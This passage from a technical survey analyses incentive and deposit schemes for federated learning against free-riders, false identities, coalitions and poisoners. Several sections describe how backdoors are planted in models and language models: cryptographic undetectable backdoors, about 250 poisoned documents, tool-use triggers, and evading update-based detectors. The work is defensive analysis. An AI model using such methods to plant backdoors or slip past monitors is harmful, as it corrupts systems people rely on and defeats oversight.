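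G need not be related to what the model is worth to the server. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the model approves them. The model might save the bank 1 million in staff costs, while the backdoor lets people borrow 50 million that they never repay.

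The server can't find out G by asking. An attacker would claim to have nothing to gain, and if the server paid attackers to stay away, honest clients would claim to be attackers.

An attacker can also give an outside gain to a client that has none. *TRAP* (2021), which designs a protocol for computers that must agree on a common record, assumes that Byzantine participants will hand over everything an attack earns to the self-interested participants who help them. If the attack earns 𝒢, each of k helpers receives 𝒢/k, and the protocol's guarantee holds only up to a maximum 𝒢. In federated learning, a saboteur who values the damage at 2,000 could offer ten ordinary clients 200 each, which is ten times the gain that the payments in the first row of the table deter.

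Limiting what an attack can earn is usually easier than estimating it. The bank could require staff approval for large loans and cap the total that the model may approve in a week. A server could also use payments to deter only attackers with modest gains, and use other defences against the rest.

### Why a backdoor can pass the test

A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so its loss on ordinary test data can be almost the same as an honest model's. Suppose one ordinary image in 10,000 happens to contain the trigger. A test set of 200 images, the size Commey and colleagues use, then has a 2% chance of including such an image. If it does, and the backdoored model gives that image's correct label a probability of only 1%, the average loss rises by 4.6/200 = 0.023, far below their threshold of 2.5. A much stricter threshold wouldn't help, since honest updates probably differ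 from one another by more than 0.023.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on handwritten digits and images of clothing, the same kinds of data that Commey and colleagues used, but with ordinary centralised training. The backdoors worked 96.7% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on images without the trigger changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. Label flipping, the only attack that Commey and colleagues tested, visibly lowered accuracy.

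*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a similar result for language-model adapters. With 23 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Yet accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% with any number of poisoned examples up to 50.

Payments become impractical as q_p approaches q_h, because the S needed to deter an attacker grows without bound. If honest updates pass 95% of the time and backdoored ones 94.9%, deterring an attacker with G = 20 requires S = 20,000.

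### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A server could respond by searching for backdoors as well as measuring loss. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this search can be infeasible when the attacker controls all of training. In their definition, the attacker produces a model and a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

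They give two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions:

- **The tester can only run the model.** The attacker can add a backdoor to any model by hiding in it a check for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. If nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.
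- **The tester can read the model's parameters and training data.** This construction works for certain simple networks with randomly chosen components. The attacker trains exactly as instructed on the correct data, but tampers with the random choices. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

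Cryptographers widely believe that these problems are hard, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a payment test that only runs the model on examples would give almost exactly the same result for a model with a signature backdoor as for the original, and no practical penalty could deter the attacker.

A client in federated learning has much less control than this attacker. The server chooses the starting parameters, and averaging the client's update with others would probably break the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data would likely be detectable. Their result applies more directly to systems that adopt one participant's whole model, as Teutonic does, provided the permitted design can accommodate the hidden check.

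One possible defense is to make the trainer prove that it ran the training algorithm correctly, with properly random choices. In federated learning, such a proof would show that a client had followed the procedure, but not that its labels were correct.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who work only through the labels of training examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Such an attacker picks a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, labels examples by that rule, and relies on training to teach it to the model. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule.

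Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. One trigger rule asked whether the number at a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and tested the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance on this second rule.

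This is of limited help to a server trying to detect a backdoor, because it involves recovering a rule from known triggers, and a server inspecting a new update has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tested a version in which the defender searched the backdoored model for likely triggers. The search worked for triggers made of up to eight text strings that all had to appear, but usually failed with ten. It also used the exact sentence that the attacker had trained the model to produce, which a server wouldn't normally know. The theorem also doesn't cover clients that bypass labels altogether by editing the parameters they send.

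### A few hundred poisoned documents

Deterrence also depends on how much effort an attack takes, and attacking a large language model may take very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

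An attack counted as successful if the trigger increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by at least 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. If an attacker instead needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, the attacker's costs stay about the same as models grow, while the models become more valuable and the attacker's gain probably increases.

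Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, but their finding should carry over to federated training in which each client computes a gradient on one batch and the server averages the gradients in proportion to batch size. This gives the same result as central training on all the batches together. If 1,000 clients held equal shares of the largest model's training text, the 250 poisoned documents would take up about 0.16% of one client's data. That client could train normally on the rest and send updates that look almost entirely honest. Federated averaging with many local steps, or a robust rule in place of the average, might weaken the attack.

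The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, so the figure of 250 isn't universal. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors meant to make a language model secretly use software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

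*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation using a simple mathematical model with a single artificial neuron. When the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong if the neuron can't adapt to it, but only ten times as strong if the neuron learns to detect it.

The main experiments of Souly and colleagues do not show whether backdoors survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

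### Detecting attacks from the updates alone

A server without test data has to judge updates by comparing them. In *Spectral Sentinel*, Mishra (2025) proposes a way to do this and claims to have found its limit. The method computes the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix, which describe how much the clients' gradients vary in different directions. If the differences between honest gradients are random and independent, these eigenvalues should follow a known pattern, the Marchenko-Pastur law. Attacks should produce eigenvalues that don't fit this pattern.

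Mishra assumes that fewer than half of the clients are attackers and that each parameter's variance among honest gradients is at most σ². The paper claims that no method using only gradients can reliably separate attacks from honest variation when

σ²f² ≥ 0.25,

where f is the share of attackers. (Elsewhere the paper uses f for their number.) With trusted test data, the limit doesn't apply.

The exact limit isn't convincing. Measuring the loss in units ten times smaller multiplies every gradient by 10 and σ² by 100, which could move a system across the limit without making attacks harder to detect. According to the short proof, attackers above the limit can match the mean and variance of honest gradients, but two sets of gradients can agree on both and still differ in other ways. The paper itself claims that its method can catch attacks that imitate these statistics. It also reports that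 adding random noise to the gradients raises the detection rate for attacks above the limit to 82.5%, and a server could add such noise itself.

The reported detection rates of 96% to 98%, with 2% of honest clients wrongly flagged, come from settings where σ²f² was at most 0.056. A separate graph shows detection falling to 45% when σ²f² is 0.25.

A weaker and much safer claim is that attackers can hide more easily when honest updates differ more from one another, so q_p rises towards q_h in any payment rule that compares updates. If the updates of attackers and honest clients have exactly the same distribution, no analysis of the updates can tell the two groups apart. The charges of Dorner and colleagues and the sign-matching payments of Witt and colleagues both face this problem.

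### Collecting the penalty

Even a perfect test does not deter an attacker who can leave without penalty. The backup system of Aiyer and colleagues serves groups such as co-workers, students in a dormitory and charities that receive donated computers. A trusted authority decides who may join and links each member's cryptographic key to a known person or organisation. Members who misbehave can therefore lose the service, pay a fine or face public disgrace. A group of hospitals could write similar penalties into a contract, which would reduce the deposit it needs from its members. An open network of strangers can penalise members only by taking what they have already deposited.

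Identifying a client is easier than proving that it deserves the penalty. In the backup system, a member signs a promise to store a file. If it later signs and returns the wrong data, the two signed messages together prove that it broke the promise. A signed update proves who sent it, but not that the sender poisoned it. The server can avoid this problem by slashing the deposit after any failed update, because it then doesn't have to prove intent.

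### Staying honest when others ignore incentives

Some clients will ignore any payment, so a designer has to know whether honest training is still the best choice for the others. A proof that honest training is a Nash equilibrium isn't enough, because it only covers the case where everyone else is honest.

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, allows for up to f participants who may do anything, because they make mistakes or because they want to wreck the mechanism. Nobody knows who they are. (He writes k for their number.) In the notation used earlier, honest training h is a fault-tolerant equilibrium if

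u(h, b) ≥ u(a, b) for every action a and every b in which at most f other clients are dishonest.

With f = 0, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, and with f = n − 1, it is best whatever the others do. Values of f in between give guarantees of intermediate strength.

With ten clients in the earlier scheme, which pays 10 for agreement, the server compares each client with one of the other nine, chosen at random. Training costs 4, copying the current model is free, and honest updates agree only with each other. If f of the other nine clients copy, an honest client expects 10(9 − f)/9 − 4 and a copier expects 10f/9.

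| Other clients that copy | Honest training | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The honest equilibrium still holds when two clients ignore incentives, but not when three do. A rule that pays each client according to the server's own test has no such limit.

Eliaz adds a second requirement, that the outcome remain acceptable even if f participants misbehave. He shows that a designer can meet both requirements for a large class of goals when there are n ≥ 3 participants and f < n/2 − 1. His proof assumes that participants know one another's preferences. The bound is the same as Krum's condition, 2f + 2 < n, although Krum deals with averaging updates, not incentives.

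The BAR model of Aiyer and colleagues divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the procedure even when it is against their own interests, while rational ones follow it only if it serves them. Their backup system tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants, or 32 out of 100, and doesn't rely on any altruists. A rational participant assumes that the maximum number of Byzantine participants are present and will do whatever harms that participant most.

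The model also distinguishes protocols that make following the protocol exactly the best choice for every rational participant from those that only guarantee the system works however rational participants exploit it. The second guarantee is easier to achieve and may be enough for federated learning. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues on many rounds of training, which tolerates a little noise, loosely resembles it.

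Another concept, (k,t)-robustness, also allows rational participants to work together. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrencies, credits it to Abraham and colleagues, who introduced it in 2006. It combines two conditions, which *Gamu Blue* (2024) states formally:

- **Resilience:** no group of up to k participants can gain by deviating together.
- **Immunity:** no group of up to t participants can make anyone else worse off, whatever it does.

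*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) explains that t is the number of participants whose utilities are unknown, so they could include a saboteur who gains any amount from outside the mechanism. Resilience must also hold while these t participants misbehave.

Immunity is hard to satisfy. The sign-matching payments of Witt and colleagues don't satisfy it, because clients that reverse their signs lower honest clients' scores. Payments based on the server's own test satisfy it for clients that want only money, but a hospital that also wants an accurate model can still lose if a poisoned update gets through.

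*SoK* cites a general proof that no protocol is (k,t)-robust if any participant may crash and communication is both necessary and costly, as it usually is for phones. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* give limits for participants who want to replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves. They can do so without knowing one another's utilities if n > 3k + 3t. If they know the utilities and can punish deviation, n > 2k + 3t is enough. With n = 100 participants and coalitions of up to k = 20, this raises the number of unpredictable participants they can withstand, t, from 13 to 19. However, a server usually lacks the knowledge of utilities that this improvement requires.

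### What robust aggregation adds

Suppose 25 of 100 clients train honestly without being paid, 60 would free-ride or poison unless honesty paid better, and 15 would misbehave whatever they were paid. Without payments, 75 clients misbehave, and no robust aggregation rule can guarantee a good model. If the server pays clients but simply averages their updates, the 60 train honestly, but any one of the other 15 can still ruin the model. If it combines payments with robust aggregation, only 15 clients misbehave, well within what robust aggregation can handle.

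This division of labour requires a payment rule that keeps the 60 honest whatever the 15 do, which a fault-tolerant equilibrium guarantees. Even then, robust aggregation provides only approximate immunity to the 15. By the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues use, the worst-case squared error with 15 bad clients is at least 15/70, or 21%, of the variance among honest updates, so the immunity weakens as honest clients' data become more varied.

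A robust aggregation rule also lowers the S needed for deterrence by reducing the attacker's potential gain, G. If one poisoned update could ruin a plain average, the attack might be worth 2,000 to a competitor. If a robust rule limits the same update to a small shift worth 20, the required S falls from 2,353 to 23.5. The server still doesn't observe G, but it has some control over how large G can be.

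Backdoors are the main attack that can get past both defences, since an update with a well-made backdoor may earn the full reward and still be included in the average.

The combination also depends on a limit on how many clients ignore incentives. Aiyer and colleagues can justify such a limit because the authority that admits members gives each of them only one identity. In an open system, the number of people can't be inferred from the number of accounts, because one person can open several.

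## False identities, coalitions and late detection

Proofs of incentive compatibility usually compare one client's payoff from deviating with its payoff from honest work. They assume that the client has a single account, acts alone and still has something to lose when the server discovers the deviation, but any of these assumptions may not hold in an open system.

### One trained model sent from many accounts

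Suppose a server pays R = 10 for every update that passes its test, honest updates pass 95% of the time, and training costs 2. A client with one account expects to earn 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 per round. If it trains once and sends the result from ten accounts, it expects to earn 10 × 9.5 − 2 = 93, because the server can pay ten times for the same work.

A deposit hardly helps, because the copies are good updates and the server returns the deposit when they pass. With D = 5, ten accounts still expect 90.5. Charging a fee e for each account doesn't help either. Each extra account brings in

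q_h R − (1 − q_h)D − e.

An honest client receives the same amount for its only account as a copier receives for each extra account, but it has to pay the training cost c out of that amount. It therefore joins only if the amount is at least c, so any payments that honest clients accept give a copier a profit of at least c for every extra account.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) claims that splitting an update among false identities is never profitable if the deposit is at least as large as the base reward for each account. But its calculation subtracts the whole deposit, as if it were a fee. With a base reward of 10, a deposit of 10 and a registration cost of 0.5, the formula implies that each extra identity loses 0.5. If the server returns the deposit, each one earns 9.5.

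The argument about fees assumes that an identity costs everyone the same. This is no longer true if the server requires a credential that honest clients already have and that is hard to get twice, such as a hospital's licence. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that, in a test, an identity check rejected every false identity and kept the model as good as it was without an attack. The check did not protect against attackers with valid credentials.

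If clients have no credentials, the server can look for copies, as Gauntlet does with its assigned texts. FoolsGold, a defence introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar. In the health-record experiments, ten false identities, which outnumbered the honest clients, trained on flipped labels. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum produced models that did worse than guessing. FoolsGold gave the false identities less than 4% of the weight and kept the model accurate. But an attacker can avoid this defence by making its updates differ, and the defence may also reduce the influence of honest clients with similar data.

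A deposit becomes useful once the server can recognise some of the copies. If the server catches 20% of them and takes their deposits, the expected payoff from an extra account is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2D, ignoring ordinary failures. This is negative when D exceeds 40. If the check also wrongly flags 1% of honest updates, each honest client loses an average of 0.01 × (10 + 40) = 0.5 per round with a deposit of 40.

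False identities can also distort the average when the server scores updates by their similarity to it. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that divides a fixed pool equally among clients whose updates are similar enough to the average. Ten false identities alongside 20 honest clients would take a third of the pool if all 30 passed.

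In training runs on handwritten digits, even random noise passed the similarity threshold late in training. Its similarity score rose from 0.12 in the second round to about 0.50 in the tenth, because the average includes every client's update, and noise of constant size makes up more of that average as honest updates shrink. Several accounts sending the same noise would probably reach the threshold sooner.

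### Paying for marginal contribution

A server could instead pay each account for what it adds. Suppose clients A and B have overlapping data. Either client's data alone is worth 10 to the server, and both together are worth 12. The simplest rule, called leave-one-out, pays each account the value that would be lost without it, which here is 2. If A opens a second account with the same data, the server would lose nothing by dropping either copy, so A's pay falls to 0. But the rule also underpays honest clients. A and B create 12 in value but receive only 4 between them, and two hospitals with identical records would get nothing.

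The Shapley value, a standard way to divide joint gains, averages the value each account adds on arrival over every order in which the accounts could join. It gives A and B 6 each. Opening a second account raises A's total because at least one of A's accounts is then more likely to arrive before B. The Banzhaf value averages the value an account adds to every possible group of the other accounts, giving each group equal weight.

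| A's accounts | A's total, leave-one-out | A's total, Shapley | A's total, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.27 | 0.12 |

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value can reward a party for copying its data when each further contribution adds less than the one before. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. As one party made up to four copies of its data, its combined payment rose and the honest party's fell. A different measure of the data's value removed the gain.

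Under the Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from a second account, but B's payment falls from 6 to 4. A competitor that benefits from B's losses might therefore copy anyway. All these figures depend on the assumption, stated by Han and colleagues, that a copy adds no value when the original is present. In federated averaging, however, a second account gives the same update more weight, which can improve or worsen the model.

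### What false-name-proofness requires

A mechanism is false-name-proof if no client can gain by using more than one account. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, require that for any set of accounts a client might use, and whatever the others do, some action from a single account pays the client at least as much after the cost of creating identities.

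This condition is demanding if the server can only count accounts. In one of their examples, a server divides 10 equally among all accounts, each account costs 0.1, and the other clients have three accounts in total. After costs, a client earns 2.4 with one account and 3.8 with two. It earns the most, about 6.8, with 14 accounts. If four clients all respond to each other in this way, together they spend about 7.5 of the 10 on accounts.

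Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that when identities are free, the best false-name-proof way to split a fixed reward into equal shares is to halve each account's payment whenever another account joins. Under this rule, a server that pays 20 clients 2 each would have to pay 2,048 each if only 10 joined. Few servers could promise that, so individual rationality and false-name-proofness are hard to combine unless the reward depends on the work.

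False names are easier to deter when a buyer is purchasing distinct pieces of work, because each name has to deliver a real component and can't just submit a copy of an existing update. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) describes a procurement mechanism in which a seller never gets paid more by spreading its components over several names.

### Coalitions that move the average

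Accounts controlled by one person form a fully coordinated coalition, but separate clients can also form coalitions. Kim and colleagues measure deviations by a single client separately from the price of gaming, which covers deviations by a fraction of clients. The deviation charge of Dorner and colleagues shows how much the results for single clients and groups can differ.

This calculation follows from their formula but does not appear in their paper. Suppose there are many clients with noiseless data, and each would send the same number μ if honest. A fraction f of them send μ + b instead.

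- The average is μ + fb.
- A coalition member is (1 − f)b away from the average and pays a charge of K(1 − f)²b². An honest client is fb away and pays Kf²b².
- The average charge is f × K(1 − f)²b² + (1 − f) × Kf²b² = Kf(1 − f)b². With many clients, this is what each one gets back when the server redistributes the charges.

A member's net charge is therefore

K(1 − f)²b² − Kf(1 − f)b² = K·b²·(1 − f)(1 − 2f).

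The same subtraction gives an honest client a net charge of −K·b²·f(1 − 2f), so the client receives money when f is below one half.

To see whether the coalition profits, one also needs the members' gain from the rise in their rivals' average squared error. The coalition raises each outsider's error by f²b², and outsiders make up a fraction 1 − f of a member's rivals. Members can subtract the shift from their own estimates, so each gains (1 − f)f²b². The charge outweighs this gain only if

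K > f² / (1 − 2f).

With few clients, the gain and the charge both grow by a factor of N/(N − 1), so the condition stays the same. A single client has f = 1/N, so the condition becomes K > 1/((N − 1)² − 1), the threshold in Dorner and colleagues' theorem. The table gives the net charges in multiples of K·b².

| f | Member's net charge | Honest client's net charge | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
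| 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.0125 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No K is enough |
| 0.7 | −0.12 | 0.28 | No K is enough |

At f = 0.7, honest clients pay the coalition, and raising K makes them pay more.

Dorner and colleagues say they have not shown that their mechanism is collusion-proof. They expect it to withstand small coalitions but to have problems once a coalition can move the average significantly. The earlier example with ten firms suggests that even two or three firms can be enough to cause problems. There, K = 0.025 is twice what is needed to deter one firm, but deterring two that act together takes 0.067, and deterring three takes 0.225. At K = 0.225, an honest firm whose data are three standard deviations from the truth would pay about 1.4, more than the 0.89 it gains by joining.

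Separate clients may find such a coalition hard to hold together. With 30 members among 100 clients, any K above about 0.01 gives each member an incentive to break the agreement secretly and send an honest update, because the reduction in its charges would outweigh the benefit it gives up by harming its rivals less. One person who controls all 30 accounts has no such incentive, so K would have to reach 0.225 to deter the attack.

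### Poisoning once and leaving

A client might train honestly for months, send one backdoored update that passes the test, withdraw its deposit and leave. The test can't deter this if it misses the backdoor, but evidence that appears later can, provided the server still holds the deposit. Let d be the probability that someone traces the damage to the client in time, and suppose nobody ever blames an honest client by mistake. If honest and poisoned work cost the same, poisoning doesn't pay when

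dD ≥ G.

The table assumes that G = 20, that the chance of discovery is 2% per week, and that tying up money costs a client 5% a year.

| Holding period | d | Deposit needed | Cost of tying up the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 7.8% | 258 | 1.0 |
| 26 weeks | 41% | 49 | 1.2 |
| 52 weeks | 65% | 31 | 1.5 |

A longer holding period costs slightly more overall but makes the deposit affordable for more clients.

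Each of these deposits covers one poisoned update. A client that trains every day for a year would have hundreds of deposits outstanding, so a server would probably let one deposit cover many rounds. But then a client that has already poisoned once risks little more by doing it again, since two attacks bring it 40 and put the same 31 at risk.

### One deposit for many rounds

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses a related problem in inference, where a finished model answers queries, rather than in training. Each provider puts up a deposit D through restaking, which reuses cryptocurrency already pledged to secure a blockchain. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. The system re-runs a random fraction v of queries and, when it catches cheating, takes a share a of whatever deposit remains. The usual security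 test considers a single query and requires the expected penalty, vaD, to be at least as large as the saving.

Suppose cheating saves 1 per query, v is 1%, a is 20% and D is 500. The expected penalty is exactly 1, so the system passes the test. But the first time it catches the provider, the deposit falls to 400 and the expected penalty to 0.8. From then on, every cheap answer makes a profit. Shang and colleagues prove that honesty can be the best long-run strategy only if

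vaD ≥ saving × (1 + δva/(1 − δ)),

where δ, the provider's patience, is roughly the probability that it will still be in the system one round later. In the example, D must be at least 519 when δ = 0.95 and about 1,500 when δ = 0.999. A provider that stays longer has more time to profit from a shrunken deposit. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence closes the gap, but a single mistaken audit would then ruin an honest provider.

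Shang and colleagues conclude that three existing systems pass the one-query test but fail the long-run one, with gains from cheating of 1.5% to 8%. Their formula for these gains assumes deposits only just large enough for one query, but the paper puts real deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a query. At the audit and slashing rates above, the expected penalty would then be at least twice the reward, while cheating saves at most 0.4 times the reward. Deposits of that size easily satisfy the inequality, so the result is better read as a warning about the test than as evidence against those systems.

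Their own mechanism audits suspicious providers more often, takes a larger share from those with bad records, and keeps deposits at risk for a time after a provider asks to leave. In one calculation with very small deposits and δ = 0.95, the system must audit 37% of queries if the audit rate does not depend on suspicion, but only 14.5% of an honest provider's queries if the rate rises strongly with suspicion.

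Because part of the punishment comes in later rounds, the guarantee holds only for providers who are patient enough. Their discount factor δ must exceed a threshold, which is about 0.93 in the main calibration. The paper assumes daily values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98, but the exit rates it reports, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply values of about 0.985 to 0.995.

More importantly for poisoning, the guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate above a chosen minimum, 10% in the suggested settings, so it doesn't cover a client that poisons one round in a thousand. In simulations with a basic slashing rate of 10%, providers that cheated and then left still earned 9.3% more than honest ones. At a rate of 20%, they earned 1.2% less, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

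After a provider asks to leave, the part of the deposit at risk falls steadily to zero, over 200 daily rounds in the suggested settings. This schedule works poorly for damage that is discovered slowly. With the discovery rates in the earlier table, a poisoner would lose 38% of its deposit on average under a steady release over a year, compared with 65% if the server kept everything until the end. The deposit would have to rise from 31 to about 52 to keep the expected penalty the same. The paper's rule for choosing the holding period also seems wrong. It requires δ to the power of the number of rounds to be at least the patience threshold, which at δ = 0.95 allows one round, not 200.

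A client that leaves with a bad record can return under a new name. Shang and colleagues therefore treat every newcomer with some suspicion, so that a new account doesn't start with a clean record. But their inequality for how much suspicion is enough is the reverse of the one their proof implies, so designers can't rely on it to set the level.

Holding periods also need an enforcer that the attackers don't control. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes how validators, who approve a blockchain's transactions, could sign up for an attack in advance, carry it out only once enough have joined to block their own punishment, and then withdraw their deposits.

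### Damage that appears after deployment

For poisoned models, the deposit's holding period should start when the model is deployed, not when the client leaves. If a client leaves on 1 March and its deposit is released evenly over the next 200 days, only 8% would still be at risk when the server deploys the model on 1 September, the first day that users could trigger a backdoor.

The restaking analysis also relies on audits that have no close equivalent in federated learning. An auditor can re-run a query to check whether the provider used the right model, but a federated learning server can't re-run a client's training without the client's data. A group of hospitals could agree to on-site inspections, but strangers on an open network probably wouldn't.

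Late evidence must also identify a particular client. To trace a backdoor months later, the server would have to store every client's updates, which weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Even then, it might only narrow the source to five clients. If it took all five deposits, honest clients would want a higher reward to cover the risk. If it took none, d would be zero and the attacker would lose nothing, however long the server had held the money.

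## Rewarding acceptance when most participants may be dishonest

The payment rules in earlier sections are meant to make honest training a client's best choice. The "game of coding" instead assumes that some participants, perhaps most, will distort their results whatever the server does, and it uses the reward to limit the distortion.

The game of coding takes its name from coding theory, which studies how to recover data from copies that contain errors. In the simplest code, repetition, a server gives the same calculation, such as the gradient of a model on public data, to several workers and compares their answers. Unlike a client in federated learning, a worker needs no data of its own. Ordinary decoding works only if honest workers outnumber dishonest ones. In the game of coding, if the answers differ too much, the server discards them all and pays nobody. An adversary that wants to earn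 the reward or distort the model therefore has to stay fairly close to the honest answers.

### One honest report and one dishonest one

*Game of Coding: Beyond Honest-Majority Assumptions* (2024) introduced the game with two workers, and Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, survey the work that followed. Let u be the correct answer, which the server doesn't know. A round has four steps:

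1. The server announces a threshold η.
2. The honest worker reports u plus a random error, which comes from rounding or approximation and never exceeds Δ in size.
3. The adversary knows u and η but not the honest worker's error. It reports u plus a distortion of its choice, which may also be random.
4. If the two reports differ by at most ηΔ, the server pays both workers and uses the average of their reports. Otherwise it discards both reports and pays nothing.

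Two honest reports can differ by up to 2Δ, so η is at least 2.

Both sides care about the probability that the server accepts, PA, and the mean squared error of its estimate when it does, MSE. The adversary wants both to be high, while the server wants a high PA and a low MSE. In the survey's first example, the utilities are

adversary: ln MSE + ¾ ln PA

server: 25 PA − MSE.

The reward doesn't appear as a sum of money. The weight of ¾ represents everything that makes the adversary want acceptance, including its pay.

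This is a Stackelberg game, in which the server moves first because it is typically a smart contract whose threshold anyone can read before reporting. The server works out the adversary's best reply to each threshold and picks the threshold that leads to the best outcome for the server. If several replies are equally good for the adversary, the server assumes the adversary will choose the one that is worst for the server.

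### How the adversary replies

Set Δ = 1, let the honest error be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and suppose the server has announced η = 6.75. The adversary adds or subtracts an amount z with equal probability. By symmetry, it is enough to consider the case where it adds z. The server accepts if z minus the honest error is at most 6.75. For z between η − 1 and η + 1, this gives

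PA = (1 + η − z)/2

MSE = [(1 + z)³ − (2z − η)³] / (24 PA).

| Distortion z | PA | MSE | Adversary's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | 1 | 8.3 | 2.12 |
| 6.14 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 2.15 |
| 7.00 | 0.375 | 14.5 | 1.94 |
| 7.50 | 0.125 | 17.5 | 1.30 |

The adversary could guarantee acceptance by choosing 5.75. It does slightly better by choosing 6.14, which gets it rejected in about one round in five but causes a larger error in the rest.

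Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives the server's options. The survey reports the acceptance probabilities and errors for thresholds of 2 and 6.75, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| η | Adversary's z | PA | MSE | Server's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 0.55 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 0.92 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
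| 12 | 11 | 1 | 30.3 | −5.3 |

The strictest threshold gives the most accurate estimates but leaves the server without an answer in 63% of rounds. The server prefers a threshold of 6.75 because it values getting an answer so highly. Two honest workers would have given a mean squared error of 0.17, so the server accepts sixty times the error it would get without an adversary.

If the adversary cared more about acceptance, with a weight of 5 on ln PA instead of ¾, it would add only 1 at η = 2. That is no more than the largest honest error, and the server would accept every round with an MSE of 0.33. A server that can afford a large reward may therefore get results almost as good as honest ones, although the papers don't model how the size of a payment affects the weight.

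The adversary can use any random distortion, not just one that takes the values z and −z. The original analysis finds the largest MSE the adversary can cause at each value of PA, and shows that causing it takes at most two pairs of the form z and −z, chosen with suitable probabilities. The resulting curve depends on η and the honest error but not on anyone's preferences, so the server can calculate it once and then find the point on it that the adversary prefers.

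### Learning what the adversary wants

The server needs to know the adversary's utility to predict its response. If the adversary's weight on acceptance were really ¼, it would respond to η = 6.75 with a distortion of about 7.1. The server would then accept only a third of rounds, with an MSE of 15.1. Its utility would be −7.0 instead of 10.1, so it would do better to abandon the calculation.

*Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) describes how the server can find a threshold by trial. The server doesn't know the correct answer, so it can't measure its error directly, but it can count how often it accepts. Whatever the adversary's preferences, its best reply lies on the curve that links PA to MSE, so the server can infer the error from the acceptance rate. It tries each threshold in a grid many times, then chooses the best.

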